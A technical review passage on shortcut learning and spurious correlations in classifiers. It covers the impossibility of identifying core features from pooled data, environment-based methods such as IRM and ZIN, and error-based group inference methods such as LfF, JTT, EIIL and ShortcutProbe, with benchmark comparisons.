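In their example, as in the log-odds calculation for imperfect cues, feature X₁ agrees with the label Y 75% of the time and feature X₂ agrees with it 85% of the time. Their errors are independent given the label, so the probability that both match it is 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. The probability that only X₁ matches is 0.1125, that only X₂ matches is 0.2125, and that neither matches is 0.0375.

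Two different processes could have produced these numbers. In the first, a fair coin sets X₁, and the label copies X₁ 75% of the time. X₂ then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, the coin sets X₂, and the label copies X₂ 85% of the time. X₁ then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. In both processes, each environment supplies half the data.

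| | Both match the label | Only X₁ matches | Only X₂ matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First process, environment 1 | 0.6000 | 0.1500 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
| First process, environment 2 | 0.6750 | 0.0750 | 0.2250 | 0.0250 |
| Second process, environment 1 | 0.6800 | 0.1200 | 0.1700 | 0.0300 |
| Second process, environment 2 | 0.5950 | 0.1050 | 0.2550 | 0.0450 |
| Either process, pooled | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

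The stable feature is easy to find if you can see the environments separately. The first two columns add up to how often X₁ agrees with the label, which is 0.75 in both environments of the first process but 0.80 and 0.70 in the second. X₂ agrees with the label at rates of 0.80 and 0.90 in the first process and 0.85 in both environments of the second. Pooling the environments removes the difference between the processes, so the last row is the same for both.

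Hedging between the two features doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the spurious feature later agrees with the label only 10% of the time. A classifier that tosses a coin whenever the features disagree has the average of their two accuracies, which is 42.5% under the first process and 47.5% under the second. Both accuracies are lower than random guessing would give.

### Coloured digits with the roles reversed

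Coloured MNIST follows the first process, with shape as X₁ and colour as X₂. Lin and colleagues built another dataset, MCOLOR, which follows the second process, so colour is the core feature and shape is the spurious one. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time.

One study compared ordinary training with IRM and two methods for unknown shortcuts, learning from failure (LfF) and EIIL. IRM, the only method given the true environments, looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment. LfF concentrates on examples that a simple network gets wrong. EIIL, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), first searches for the division of the data that most strongly violates the invariance condition, then trains an invariant model on the resulting environments.

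| | Coloured MNIST, training | Coloured MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the core feature alone | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

EIIL relied on shape in both datasets. This was right for Coloured MNIST, where it did as well as IRM without needing the environments, but wrong for the second dataset. Ordinary training, LfF and EIIL each have almost the same training accuracy on both datasets, which agrees with the theory that the two are indistinguishable without the environments. IRM's training accuracy differs by 13.5 points between them because IRM was given the environments.

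### The theorem

Theorem 1 in *ZIN* extends the example to other distributions. Let X_v be the stable features, X_s the spurious ones, and P(X, Y) the pooled distribution of inputs and labels. According to the theorem, there is a different set of stable features, X′_v, that includes at least part of X_s and produces exactly the same P(X, Y) when combined with suitable noise. The input may mix the features in any way that still allows them to be recovered. The only other stated condition, P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0, excludes almost no distributions.

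The proof is short. For a single stable feature, it rests on an identity that holds for every distribution:

$$P(X_v,X_s,Y)=P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)$$

Read from left to right, this describes a process in which the spurious feature comes first, the label depends on it, and the original stable feature comes last. Such a causal process only requires that each step be a fixed function of the earlier variables and independent random noise, and each step here can be written that way. If there are several stable features, the proof exchanges only one of them for the spurious ones.

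For Waterbirds, the alternative process is one in which the background produces the label. This seems absurd because we know that a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird, but that knowledge comes from outside the dataset. The background would produce the labels if the annotators had been recording habitats, and *Navigating Shortcuts* treats the background as the core feature for that task. Alavi makes the related claim that two causal models with the same training distribution can disagree on every group in which some shortcut points to the wrong label.

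### Whether real data are an exception

Real images have regularities that arbitrary distributions need not have. Backgrounds and watermarks are often easier for a network to extract than the object, and examples that share a spurious feature often cluster in a network's representation. A method that relies on such regularities might work on most datasets people care about, even if it is possible to construct one on which it fails.

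Lin and colleagues suggest that existing methods improve results in the settings their designers considered because of assumptions about spurious features. EIIL, LfF and Just Train Twice need a first model that relies heavily on the spurious feature. Heterogeneous risk minimisation depends on spurious features differing more between clusters of examples than causal ones do. Lin and colleagues object that these assumptions may not hold and ask researchers to state them explicitly.

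Their simulations show how much can depend on such an assumption. They generated data with one core and one spurious feature in two training environments, then tested each model at four strengths of the spurious association. The table gives the lowest of the four test accuracies. The spurious feature's average reliability is its mean over the training environments.

| Core feature's reliability | Spurious feature's average reliability | Ordinary training | EIIL |
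|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% |

EIIL did worse than ordinary training only in the first row of the table, where the core feature was clearly more reliable than the spurious one. Lin and colleagues suggest that the first-stage model may have learned both features, and the pattern in the table supports this. On real data, EIIL raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.8% when classifying land cover in a region absent from the training data, but it increased the worst squared error from 0.67 to 1.39 when predicting house prices.

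Some methods state their assumption. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) assigns each example to the class whose centre is nearest in the network's representation, and treats it as a minority example if that isn't its own class. The paper's theory requires the spurious feature to be strong enough for this to work. The paper also acknowledges that in some classes every example may be nearest to its own class's centre, in which case the method can't divide the class. However, a developer who doesn't know the spurious feature can't directly check how strong it is.

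The strength of a feature's association with the label isn't a reliable guide either. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured mutual information, the amount that a feature reveals about the label, in two real datasets. In a collection of films labelled by genre, features of appearance and surroundings were more informative than several features that mostly belonged to the core. In recordings of acted emotions, core features of facial expression and spurious features of surface appearance were about equally informative. Removing the features most strongly associated with the label would have discarded some core features in these datasets, but so would keeping only the most strongly associated ones.

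The objection is therefore right that the theorem doesn't rule out success for every method on every dataset, but it doesn't help a developer choose which assumption to use on a new one. Success on familiar benchmarks is only weak evidence that a method will work on a new dataset, because a method can pass Coloured MNIST by discounting colour and then fail where colour is the core feature.

### Information that breaks the tie

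The most direct addition to the training data is an environment index, such as the hospital that supplied each X-ray, because it makes the separate rows of the joint table visible. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives conditions under which several environments identify the right set of predictors in its model. Leaving out a true predictor or adding a spurious one must make the association between the selected predictors and the outcome vary between environments. Spurious predictors also must not be able to compensate exactly for an omitted true predictor.

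An auxiliary variable, such as the time or place of a recording, can substitute for environment labels if the spurious association varies with it. Lin and colleagues' method infers the environments from such variables.

Another possibility is to intervene, for example by repainting a digit and asking whether its label should change. Under the first process it shouldn't, but under the second it usually should. The edited picture alone doesn't show which is correct, so a person or some other check has to supply the answer. Similarly, Alavi's guarantee for classifiers trained on edits bounds the error only under shifts that the accepted, valid edits can produce, so it doesn't cover shortcuts that no edit changes.

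A few labels from the target distribution can also be enough. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label 10% of the time in the target data. Among examples on which X₁ and X₂ disagree, X₁ is then right 96% of the time under the first process and 2% of the time under the second, so a handful of labelled examples would usually show which process generated the data.

### When an auxiliary variable is good enough

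The method that Lin and colleagues propose, also called ZIN, takes an auxiliary variable Z for each example and learns a function ρ that uses Z to divide the examples into K environments. Its objective is

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\;R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

Φ extracts features, ω is the classifier that all environments share, and ω_k is a classifier fitted to environment k alone. R is the average loss on all the data, and R_k is the loss in environment k. The bracket measures how much the loss in an environment falls when it has its own classifier, which is zero if the features are stable. Training adjusts ρ, which divides the data into environments, to make this reduction as large as possible, and adjusts Φ and ω to keep it small.

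Two conditions determine whether this works. H(Y | A) stands for the uncertainty about the label that remains once A is known. The first condition is that no division based on Z adds information about the label beyond what the core features give:

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho$$

The second is that for each spurious feature there is some division that does add information, by at least a fixed amount C > 0:

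$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C$$

In the two-process example, Z could be the environment index. Under the first process, knowing the environment reduces the uncertainty left by X₂ from 0.610 to 0.595 bits and doesn't change the 0.811 bits left by X₁. X₁ therefore meets the first condition, and X₂ meets the second. The reduction is only about 0.014 bits, even though the reliability of X₂ differs by ten percentage points between the environments.

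Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are sufficient if the model is flexible enough, every feature contributes information of its own, and combining a spurious feature with others does not make the penalty vanish. They also prove, under similar assumptions, that each condition is necessary for their method. The method discards some core features if the first condition fails and keeps a spurious one if the second fails.

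The training data cannot serve as Z because this violates the first condition. A function of the inputs and labels can put every waterbird in one environment and every landbird in the other. The environment then determines the label, so even the bird's shape appears unstable. EIIL has the same problem because it assigns each example to an environment individually.

Lin and colleagues tested different choices of Z on simulated data in which the spurious association varied from south to north but not from west to east. The core feature was 80% reliable. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 16.6% in the worst test environment.

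| Variable used as Z | First condition holds | Second condition holds | Lowest test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | yes | yes | 77.3% |
| North–south coordinate | yes | yes | 77.2% |
| East–west coordinate | yes | no | 16.8% |
| The input | no | yes | 26.0% |
| The input and the label | no | yes | 58.9% |

Using an irrelevant variable was thus as bad as using none. On the land-cover task, location gave 66.1% and climate 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that climate contains information about the type of land cover, which the first condition forbids.

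Another ZIN experiment trained a model to recognise smiles in CelebA photographs, with gender made a spurious feature. Worst test accuracy was 47.6% both with ordinary training and with ZIN using one annotation other than gender. It rose to 63.5% when ZIN used four annotations and 67.3% when it used seven. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender. Using ZIN still required someone to choose annotations related to gender, though not to name gender itself. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which smiling probably makes more visible, so the first condition may not have held exactly.

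The first condition generally requires knowing how Z relates to the label. Lin and colleagues advise against using any Z that directly causes the label or results from it. This requires less knowledge than naming the shortcut, but one can't confirm from the pooled inputs and labels that a variable meets the requirement.

### Later attempts to weaken the requirement

In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) search the input for a part that is independent of the label and use it as Z to form the environments. Unlike the first condition above, this independence can be tested without knowing the core features.

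Suppose two cameras took the Waterbirds photographs, with the same proportion of waterbirds in each camera's pictures, but the birds were on matching backgrounds in 99% of one camera's pictures and 91% of the other's. The trace that a camera leaves in its pictures is then independent of the label, and sorting the pictures by that trace shows that the background predicts the label more reliably for one camera than for the other.

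The proof relies on the assumption of faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, never because several influences happen to cancel out. Under faithfulness, a feature independent of the label can't be an effect of the label, so it adds no information about the label once the label's direct causes are known. The alternative process from Theorem 1 still fits the data, but faithfulness excludes it, because if the background caused the label, the camera and the label could be independent only through an exact cancellation. The example with X₁ and X₂ has no third feature to use, so the impossibility result still holds there.

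The results depend on how well the method finds such a feature. On the smiling task, a version that learned the feature reached a worst accuracy of 60.3%. A version that selected it from the network's outputs reached 45.7%, lower than with ordinary training. The guarantee covers features that the learner can select directly, but features in a photograph have to be extracted first.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove the same impossibility for graphs, such as diagrams of molecules, in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* In their example, the core part of the graph disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments. The spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. Both parts disagree 20% of the time in the pooled data, so swapping them would leave the pooled disagreement rates unchanged.

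Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to exclude such cases. The association between each spurious part and the label must differ between at least two environments, and the core and spurious parts must never be equally strongly associated with the label. They say the second assumption resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*, but as stated, it doesn't seem to. In both processes, X₁ and X₂ differ in strength in every environment, and the spurious feature's association with the label varies across environments. Both processes therefore satisfy the assumptions and still produce the same data, so knowing that the strengths differ isn't enough to tell which feature is spurious.

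Their method also gets information from an assistant model, which has to be sensitive to changes in the spurious part. It splits the examples by whether the assistant predicts their labels correctly, then looks for the part of the graph whose association with the label is the same in both sets. If the assistant predicts from X₂, then X₂ matches the label in all of one set and none of the other, while X₁ matches it 75% of the time in both. The method would therefore choose X₁, which is correct only under the first process. If the assistant predicted from X₁ instead, the method would choose X₂, so the choice of assistant determines which feature the method chooses.

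### What environments still can't settle

Even with the true environments, IRM doesn't always find the core feature. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for a linear model that no amount of data identifies the core features if the spurious association is equally strong in every environment. The chest tube that Zech and colleagues describe could be such a case. If tubes accompany collapsed lungs at every hospital, dividing the X-rays by hospital would make the tube look like a core feature. A complete correlation has the same effect, since the spurious feature then always matches the label in every environment.

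The number of environments matters too. In the linear model, a condition that guarantees success requires at least d − k + 1 environments, where d is the number of features and k the number of core ones. With ten features, five of them core, that is six. Lin and colleagues use a different guarantee for linearly mixed features, which requires at least eight environments if the model keeps a five-dimensional representation of a ten-dimensional input. Fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary more simply, but the three hospital systems in the X-ray study would satisfy neither condition.

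Environments that hardly differ are of little use even if there are many of them. Under further assumptions, Zhou and colleagues show that the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2}$$

where |𝓔| is the number of environments and γ measures how much the spurious association varies between them. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required. In a simulation, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the proportion of core features that a method found from 20% to 100%.

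The results on photographs are less informative because the association between bird and background was much weaker in the high-diversity setting than in the low-diversity one. IRM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74% in the low-diversity setting to 86% in the high-diversity setting, but the accuracy of ordinary training also rose, from 68% to 84%. IRM's advantage shrank from six points to two.

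Recorded environments may also divide the data poorly. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, four regions formed two pairs, and the regions within each pair had identical spurious associations. IRM's lowest test accuracy was 82.2% with the four true regions, while ZIN, which merged the duplicates, had a lowest test accuracy of 87.2%.

IRM, like Group DRO, can also fail when a large network memorises its training examples. Lin and colleagues avoided this on CelebA by keeping a pretrained network fixed and training only what came after it. They note that there is no guarantee for general nonlinear feature extractors, whether or not the environments are given, so the theory doesn't cover most image networks trained end to end.

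The invariance penalty can also fail when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. If the bird determines the label, the background adds no further information, so a model that uses both has no penalty in any environment. Lin and colleagues assume this case doesn't occur, arguing that real labels usually contain some noise. When it does occur, gradient descent can still give the background a large weight, and the penalty may do little to correct it.

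Finally, even when the data identify a solution, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with known environments in which an exhaustive search finds the core feature from a moderate number of examples. They show that any fast algorithm that did the same would also solve a problem they assume is hard. An established conjecture motivates this assumption, but they don't derive it from that conjecture. In a simulation with 20 features, four of them core, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. There are only 4,845 ways to choose four features out of 20, but an image network has thousands of features, which makes too many combinations to search in practice.

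## Inferring the affected groups from a model's errors

When nobody has recorded groups or environments, a classifier's mistakes may help reconstruct them. A network that relies on the background classifies most Waterbirds images correctly but misclassifies mallards in forests and sparrows on lakes. If its errors are mostly minority examples, a developer can give those images more weight without knowing what they have in common. Training data alone can't reveal the shortcut in general, so this works only if the network relies mainly on the shortcut, the data contain minority examples, and the errors don't come mostly from wrong labels or from images that are hard for other reasons.

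### Training two networks side by side

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Learning from Failure* that networks learn majority and minority examples at different times. When a shortcut was harmful, the loss on majority examples quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on minority examples rose at first and started to fall only after the majority loss was close to zero.

Their method, Learning from Failure (LfF), exaggerates this difference. It trains one network to be as biased as possible, using a loss called generalised cross-entropy:

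$$\ell_{\text{GCE}}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p to the power q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual gradient, while one with p = 0.01 keeps only 10%. Training therefore emphasizes examples the network already classifies well and does little to correct its mistakes.

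A second network trains at the same time with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has the weight

$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D}$$

where ℓ_B is the biased network's cross-entropy on that example and ℓ_D is the second network's. Suppose the second network is still undecided and gives the right label a probability of 0.5 on every picture. If the biased network gives a mallard on a lawn a probability of only 0.05 of being a waterbird, the picture's weight is 3.00/(3.00 + 0.69) = 0.81. If it gives a mallard on a lake a probability of 0.99, the weight is about 0.014. The developer keeps the second network and discards the first.

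Nam and colleagues tested LfF on a version of Coloured MNIST with all ten digits, in which 99% of the training images had the usual colour for their digit. On test images where colour was unrelated to the digit, ordinary training scored 50.3% and LfF 74.0%. The gain disappeared when they trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy, which lowered the score to 49.9%. An ordinary network had also learned something about the digits and got about half of the minority examples right, while the deliberately biased network did little better than guessing on them. LfF therefore needs a first network that uses the shortcut and little else.

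### Upweighting the first network's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) does the same job in two separate stages. A developer trains a network in the ordinary way for T passes over the data and collects the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set E. The developer then trains a new network that counts each example in E λ times:

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

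The first network isn't deliberately biased, so the results depend heavily on when its training stops. If it trains for too long, it memorises the minority examples and the error set becomes empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60 and fell when T was much smaller or larger. With the best settings (T = 60, λ = 100 and strong weight decay), JTT reached 86.7% on the worst group, compared with 78.0% for LfF and 72.6% for ordinary training. All three methods were tuned on group-labelled validation data.

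They also used the group labels to see what was in the error set. The proportions they report imply roughly the following numbers, which can be used to calculate each group's weight in the second stage.

| | Training images | In the error set | Total weight with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,900 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 6,900 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 |
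| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,500 |

The error set identified minority examples poorly. More than half of its 257 or so images were majority examples, and it missed about half of the 240 minority examples. It still had the desired effect on the second stage, because the images on which the background rule was right carried only about 61% of the total weight, down from 95%.

The misclassified waterbirds on water were useful. Without them in the error set, landbirds on water would outweigh waterbirds on water by more than six to one, and water would become a clue for "landbird". Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random image from the same group had almost no effect (86.0%). So JTT needs roughly the right mixture of groups in the error set, but the specific images don't matter much.

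Keeping the error set fixed during the second stage also helps. Replacing it every 10 passes with the second network's current mistakes gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when replacing it every 50 passes. A network that has just corrected its errors on minority examples makes new errors elsewhere, and updating the error set shifts the extra weight to those new errors.

### Turning the errors into environments

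EIIL uses the first model's behaviour to construct environments. Let mᵢ be that model's margin on example i, which is positive if its answer is right. If someone multiplied all the model's scores by a number slightly above 1, the loss on example i would change at the rate

$$d_i=-\frac{m_i}{1+e^{m_i}}$$

This is negative for a right answer, since more confidence would help, and positive for a wrong one. EIIL places a share qᵢ of each example in one environment and the rest in the other, and looks for the shares that maximise

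$$\Big(\sum_i q_i\,d_i\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_i (1-q_i)\,d_i\Big)^2$$

Each bracket is zero when the model's scale is the best one for that environment. A large total therefore means the division strongly violates IRM's condition that one classifier should be best in every environment. The total is largest when one environment contains all the examples with positive rates and the other contains all those with negative rates. With two classes, EIIL thus separates the examples the first model gets right from those it gets wrong.

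The second stage trains an invariant model on these environments or uses them as the groups for Group DRO. It discards whichever feature the first model relied on, even if that is the core feature, as on the digits with reversed roles. The method of Chen and colleagues, which uses an assistant model, does the same.

### Clustering instead of counting errors

A network that has memorised its training images makes no errors on them, but it may still represent waterbirds on land differently from waterbirds on water. GEORGE (Sohoni et al., 2020) relies on this difference. It trains a network in the ordinary way, clusters the examples of each class by the network's internal representation, and uses the clusters as the groups for Group DRO. But clusters form around any large difference within a class. Waterbirds could instead divide into swimming and flying birds, and balancing those clusters would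 leave the background as predictive as before.

SPARE, from 2024, tries to avoid this by clustering early in training, when the network's outputs should mainly reflect the shortcut. As Alavi describes it, SPARE takes the outputs after a few passes and divides each class into two to six clusters, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly. It then trains on examples drawn with probability proportional to

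$$\left(\frac{1}{\text{size of the example's cluster}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

If the clusters of waterbirds matched the backgrounds, they would contain 1,057 and 56 images. With λ = 1, training would draw equally often from both clusters, and with λ = 2 it would draw about 19 times as often from the smaller one.

When Alavi ran SPARE with the same optimiser as the other methods, the early outputs didn't separate the minority groups. With the optimiser settings from the original paper, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 74.4%, almost the same as the 74.1% from ordinary training. On UrbanCars it rose from 20.0% to 32.3%. Alavi reimplemented SPARE from its description because no code was available, so the original might do better.

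### Looking for what the errors share

In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) try to locate the shortcut inside the network without sorting the training examples into groups. They start with examples from different classes that the network gives the same label. If it labels both a pelican and a sparrow as waterbirds when each is pictured on a lake, the feature the two pictures share may be the water.

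ShortcutProbe takes a trained network and a set of held-out images with class labels. It first learns a matrix A whose K columns are directions in the network's representation φ(x). The projection

$$P=A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

keeps only the part of φ(x) that lies along those directions. Training adjusts A so that the last layer, given only Pφ(x), still produces the network's original answer for the pelican and for the sparrow. A penalty keeps Pφ(x) close to φ(x).

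The second step freezes A and all the layers except the last, then retrains the last layer to minimise

$$\lambda\,\frac{L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{proj}}}$$

L_full is the loss when the last layer receives the whole representation, and L_proj is the loss when it receives only the projection. The ratio is small if the last layer can predict the correct label from the whole representation but not from the supposed shortcut alone.

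This method also assumes that the errors come from the shortcut. If the network mistook some landbirds for waterbirds because of their long beaks, A could capture beak length, and the second step would make the last layer ignore a core feature.

Some results suggest that finding the shortcut only partly explains why the method works. In a test on chest X-rays, Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones, and the method still did better than with no directions. On Waterbirds, the method improved worst-group accuracy a great deal when it used held-out images but hardly at all when it used training images. Their explanation is that the network already classified most of the training images correctly. But the standard held-out images for Waterbirds, unlike the training images, show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so retraining the last layer on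 them weakens the background shortcut whatever the method.

Their comparison with DFR supports this second explanation. DFR normally needs group labels, but Zheng and colleagues balanced its data by class only. It still reached 90.3% on the worst group in Waterbirds, close to ShortcutProbe's 90.8%. On CelebA, whose standard held-out photographs aren't balanced in this way, DFR reached 72.2% and ShortcutProbe 83.4%, so ShortcutProbe does seem to help there.

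### Whether the first network relies on the shortcut

Nam and colleagues also tested a spurious feature that is harder to learn than the core feature. They used the same coloured digits but made colour the label and the digit the spurious feature. Although the two still matched in 99% of the training images, a network trained in the ordinary way scored 99.97% on test images where they were unrelated. The losses on majority and minority examples were almost indistinguishable during training, so they could not be used to infer the groups. An ordinary network's errors therefore reveal only shortcuts that are easier to learn than the core feature. This limitation would be harmless if the network completely ignored the harder spurious features.

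"Learning from Failure" (LfF) describes the knowledge its method requires as a "yes/no type of knowledge" about whether the shortcut in the data is learned first. This is certainly less than a group label for every image. But a developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't easily answer the question, and the correct answer is "no" for a network that learns the core feature first.

Data with several shortcuts are harder still, because errors from any single stopping point may reflect only some of them, as on UrbanCars.

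### Rare classes, hard examples and wrong labels

Errors often reflect a rare class more than a shortcut. Only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, and the JTT paper suggests this is why so many waterbirds on water were in the error set. The effect was stronger on the online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic, where mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. Toxic comments, the rare class, were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, no matter which group they mentioned, while non-toxic comments were less than a tenth as common.

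JTT still raised worst-group accuracy on these comments from 57.4% to 69.3%. But the researchers note that just balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as Group DRO, which reached 69.9%. JTT's success here is therefore weak evidence that errors can identify examples that contradict a shortcut.

In the sentence-pair task, where negation words are the shortcut, the worst group made up 2.2% of the error set, only 2.2 times its share of the training data, so nearly all the extra weight went to other groups. JTT raised worst-group accuracy on this task from 67.9% to 72.6%, about half the improvement Group DRO achieved with group labels.

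Wrong labels can do more damage. Suppose the first network follows the background perfectly and 5% of the Waterbirds labels, chosen at random, are wrong. About 228 of the 4,555 majority examples then have a label that contradicts the background, so they enter the error set. About 12 of the 240 minority examples leave it because their wrong labels match the background. The error set then contains 228 minority examples and 228 mislabelled majority examples, so half of it is misleading.

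With λ = 100, examples with wrong labels would carry about 46% of the total weight in the second stage, up from 5% in the original data. A rule based on the bird would be right on only 54% of the weight. A rule that reverses the background, so that land means "waterbird", would be right on 91%, because every upweighted example contradicts the background. A λ of about 9.5, which gives the error set half the total weight, would be much safer. A rule based on the bird would then be right on 75% of the weight, and one based on the background on 50%, though examples with wrong labels would still carry a quarter of the weight.

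The share of mislabelled examples in the error set depends on how rare the minority examples are. If minority examples made up 1% of the data instead of 5%, the same amount of label noise would fill about 84% of the error set. The timing of learning doesn't distinguish the two kinds of example. Nam and colleagues compare minority examples to mislabelled ones, and earlier research had found that networks also learn mislabelled examples late.

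### Group labels in the validation data

Many methods that papers describe as not needing group labels still need them for choosing settings. JTT has T and λ in addition to the usual learning rate and weight decay, and LfF has q. *Just Train Twice* compares choosing these settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels, with choosing them by average accuracy, which doesn't.

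| Worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LfF, Waterbirds | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| LfF, CelebA | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT, CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Ordinary training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. A developer who has a validation set with group labels would therefore do better with ordinary training than with JTT tuned without those labels. According to *Just Train Twice*, choosing settings by average accuracy typically leads to weaker weight decay and longer training, which lets a network memorise the minority examples.

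JTT can work with few labels. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, it still reached 86.9%, though with a twentieth it fell to 76.0%. But half of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land, whereas a random sample of 119 training images would contain only one or two waterbirds on land, too few to measure accuracy on that group. The bigger difficulty is that someone must know to label the backgrounds, which, as the researchers acknowledge, requires awareness of the spurious correlation.

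One substitute is worst-class accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the class where it does worst. It needs only ordinary labels, and Zheng and colleagues used it to choose their models. It can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well for every class. On held-out data with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, the background rule is right on 95% of landbirds and 95% of waterbirds, so its worst-class accuracy is 95%. The rule's worst-class accuracy falls to 50% on the standard validation set, but only because the set's creators balanced the backgrounds.

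Worst-class accuracy is more useful when the worst group belongs to a class on which the model does badly overall. On CelebA, for example, the worst group is blond men, and blond people are the rarer class. A model chosen by worst-class accuracy will do better on blond people overall, and probably on blond men too. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't count on the worst group belonging to such a class.

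Another option is to fix the training schedule in advance and keep the final network, as Alavi did for the methods that had no group labels. This avoids the hidden use of labels but may leave a method with unsuitable settings. Some hidden use can also remain if the settings come from earlier papers. For example, Alavi took SPARE's clustering time and sampling strength from its original paper, and lists SPARE among the methods that use group-labelled validation data.

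Differences in model selection can make published comparisons misleading. Zheng and colleagues say that group labels were unavailable in their main comparison, and they report a worst-group accuracy for JTT of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. *Just Train Twice* reports the same Waterbirds figure with group labels and the same CelebA figure without them. If these figures reflect different selection rules, the comparison makes JTT look too good on Waterbirds and much worse on CelebA.

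### The methods under one training set-up

Alavi compared many of these methods using the same pretrained network, the same optimiser for each dataset and the same number of training steps, without tuning each method. Besides Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA, the comparison includes Spawrious, a set of dog pictures in which the landscape is the spurious feature. Its one-to-one version mostly pairs each class with one landscape in training, while its many-to-many version shows each class in two landscapes and tests it in others. All figures are worst-group accuracies averaged over three runs.

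| Method | What it used group labels for | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| EIIL | Nothing | 76.8% | 25.1% | 44.4% | 50.5% | 29.9% |
| SPARE | Nothing directly | 76.4% | 22.9% | 45.4% | 49.7% | 24.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | Nothing | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
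| JTT | Choosing when to stop | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing when to stop | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| DFR | Retraining and tuning the last layer | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |

Among the last four methods, DFR does best on both Waterbirds and CelebA, followed by Group DRO, ShortcutProbe and JTT. On UrbanCars, ShortcutProbe does slightly better than DFR and clearly better than Group DRO, even though DFR and Group DRO had labels for both shortcuts. On Spawrious, Group DRO leads in the one-to-one version and DFR in the many-to-many version, while ShortcutProbe does no better than ordinary training and JTT does somewhat worse.

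EIIL and SPARE improved worst-group accuracy by at most about five points on any dataset and lowered it on both versions of Spawrious. EIIL's first model was a network trained for one pass over the data. A different stopping time might have given better environments, but a developer without group labels would have no obvious way to find the right one.

ShortcutProbe's results depend largely on the kind of held-out data it received. The validation sets for Waterbirds and UrbanCars contain every combination of class and spurious feature in balanced numbers, or at least spread each class evenly over the backgrounds. Spawrious has no official validation set, so Alavi held out a random fifth of the training data. This left the association between class and spurious feature intact, so ShortcutProbe gained nothing. Its good results on Waterbirds and UrbanCars are thus partly due to people who knew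 the shortcuts and built the validation sets accordingly.

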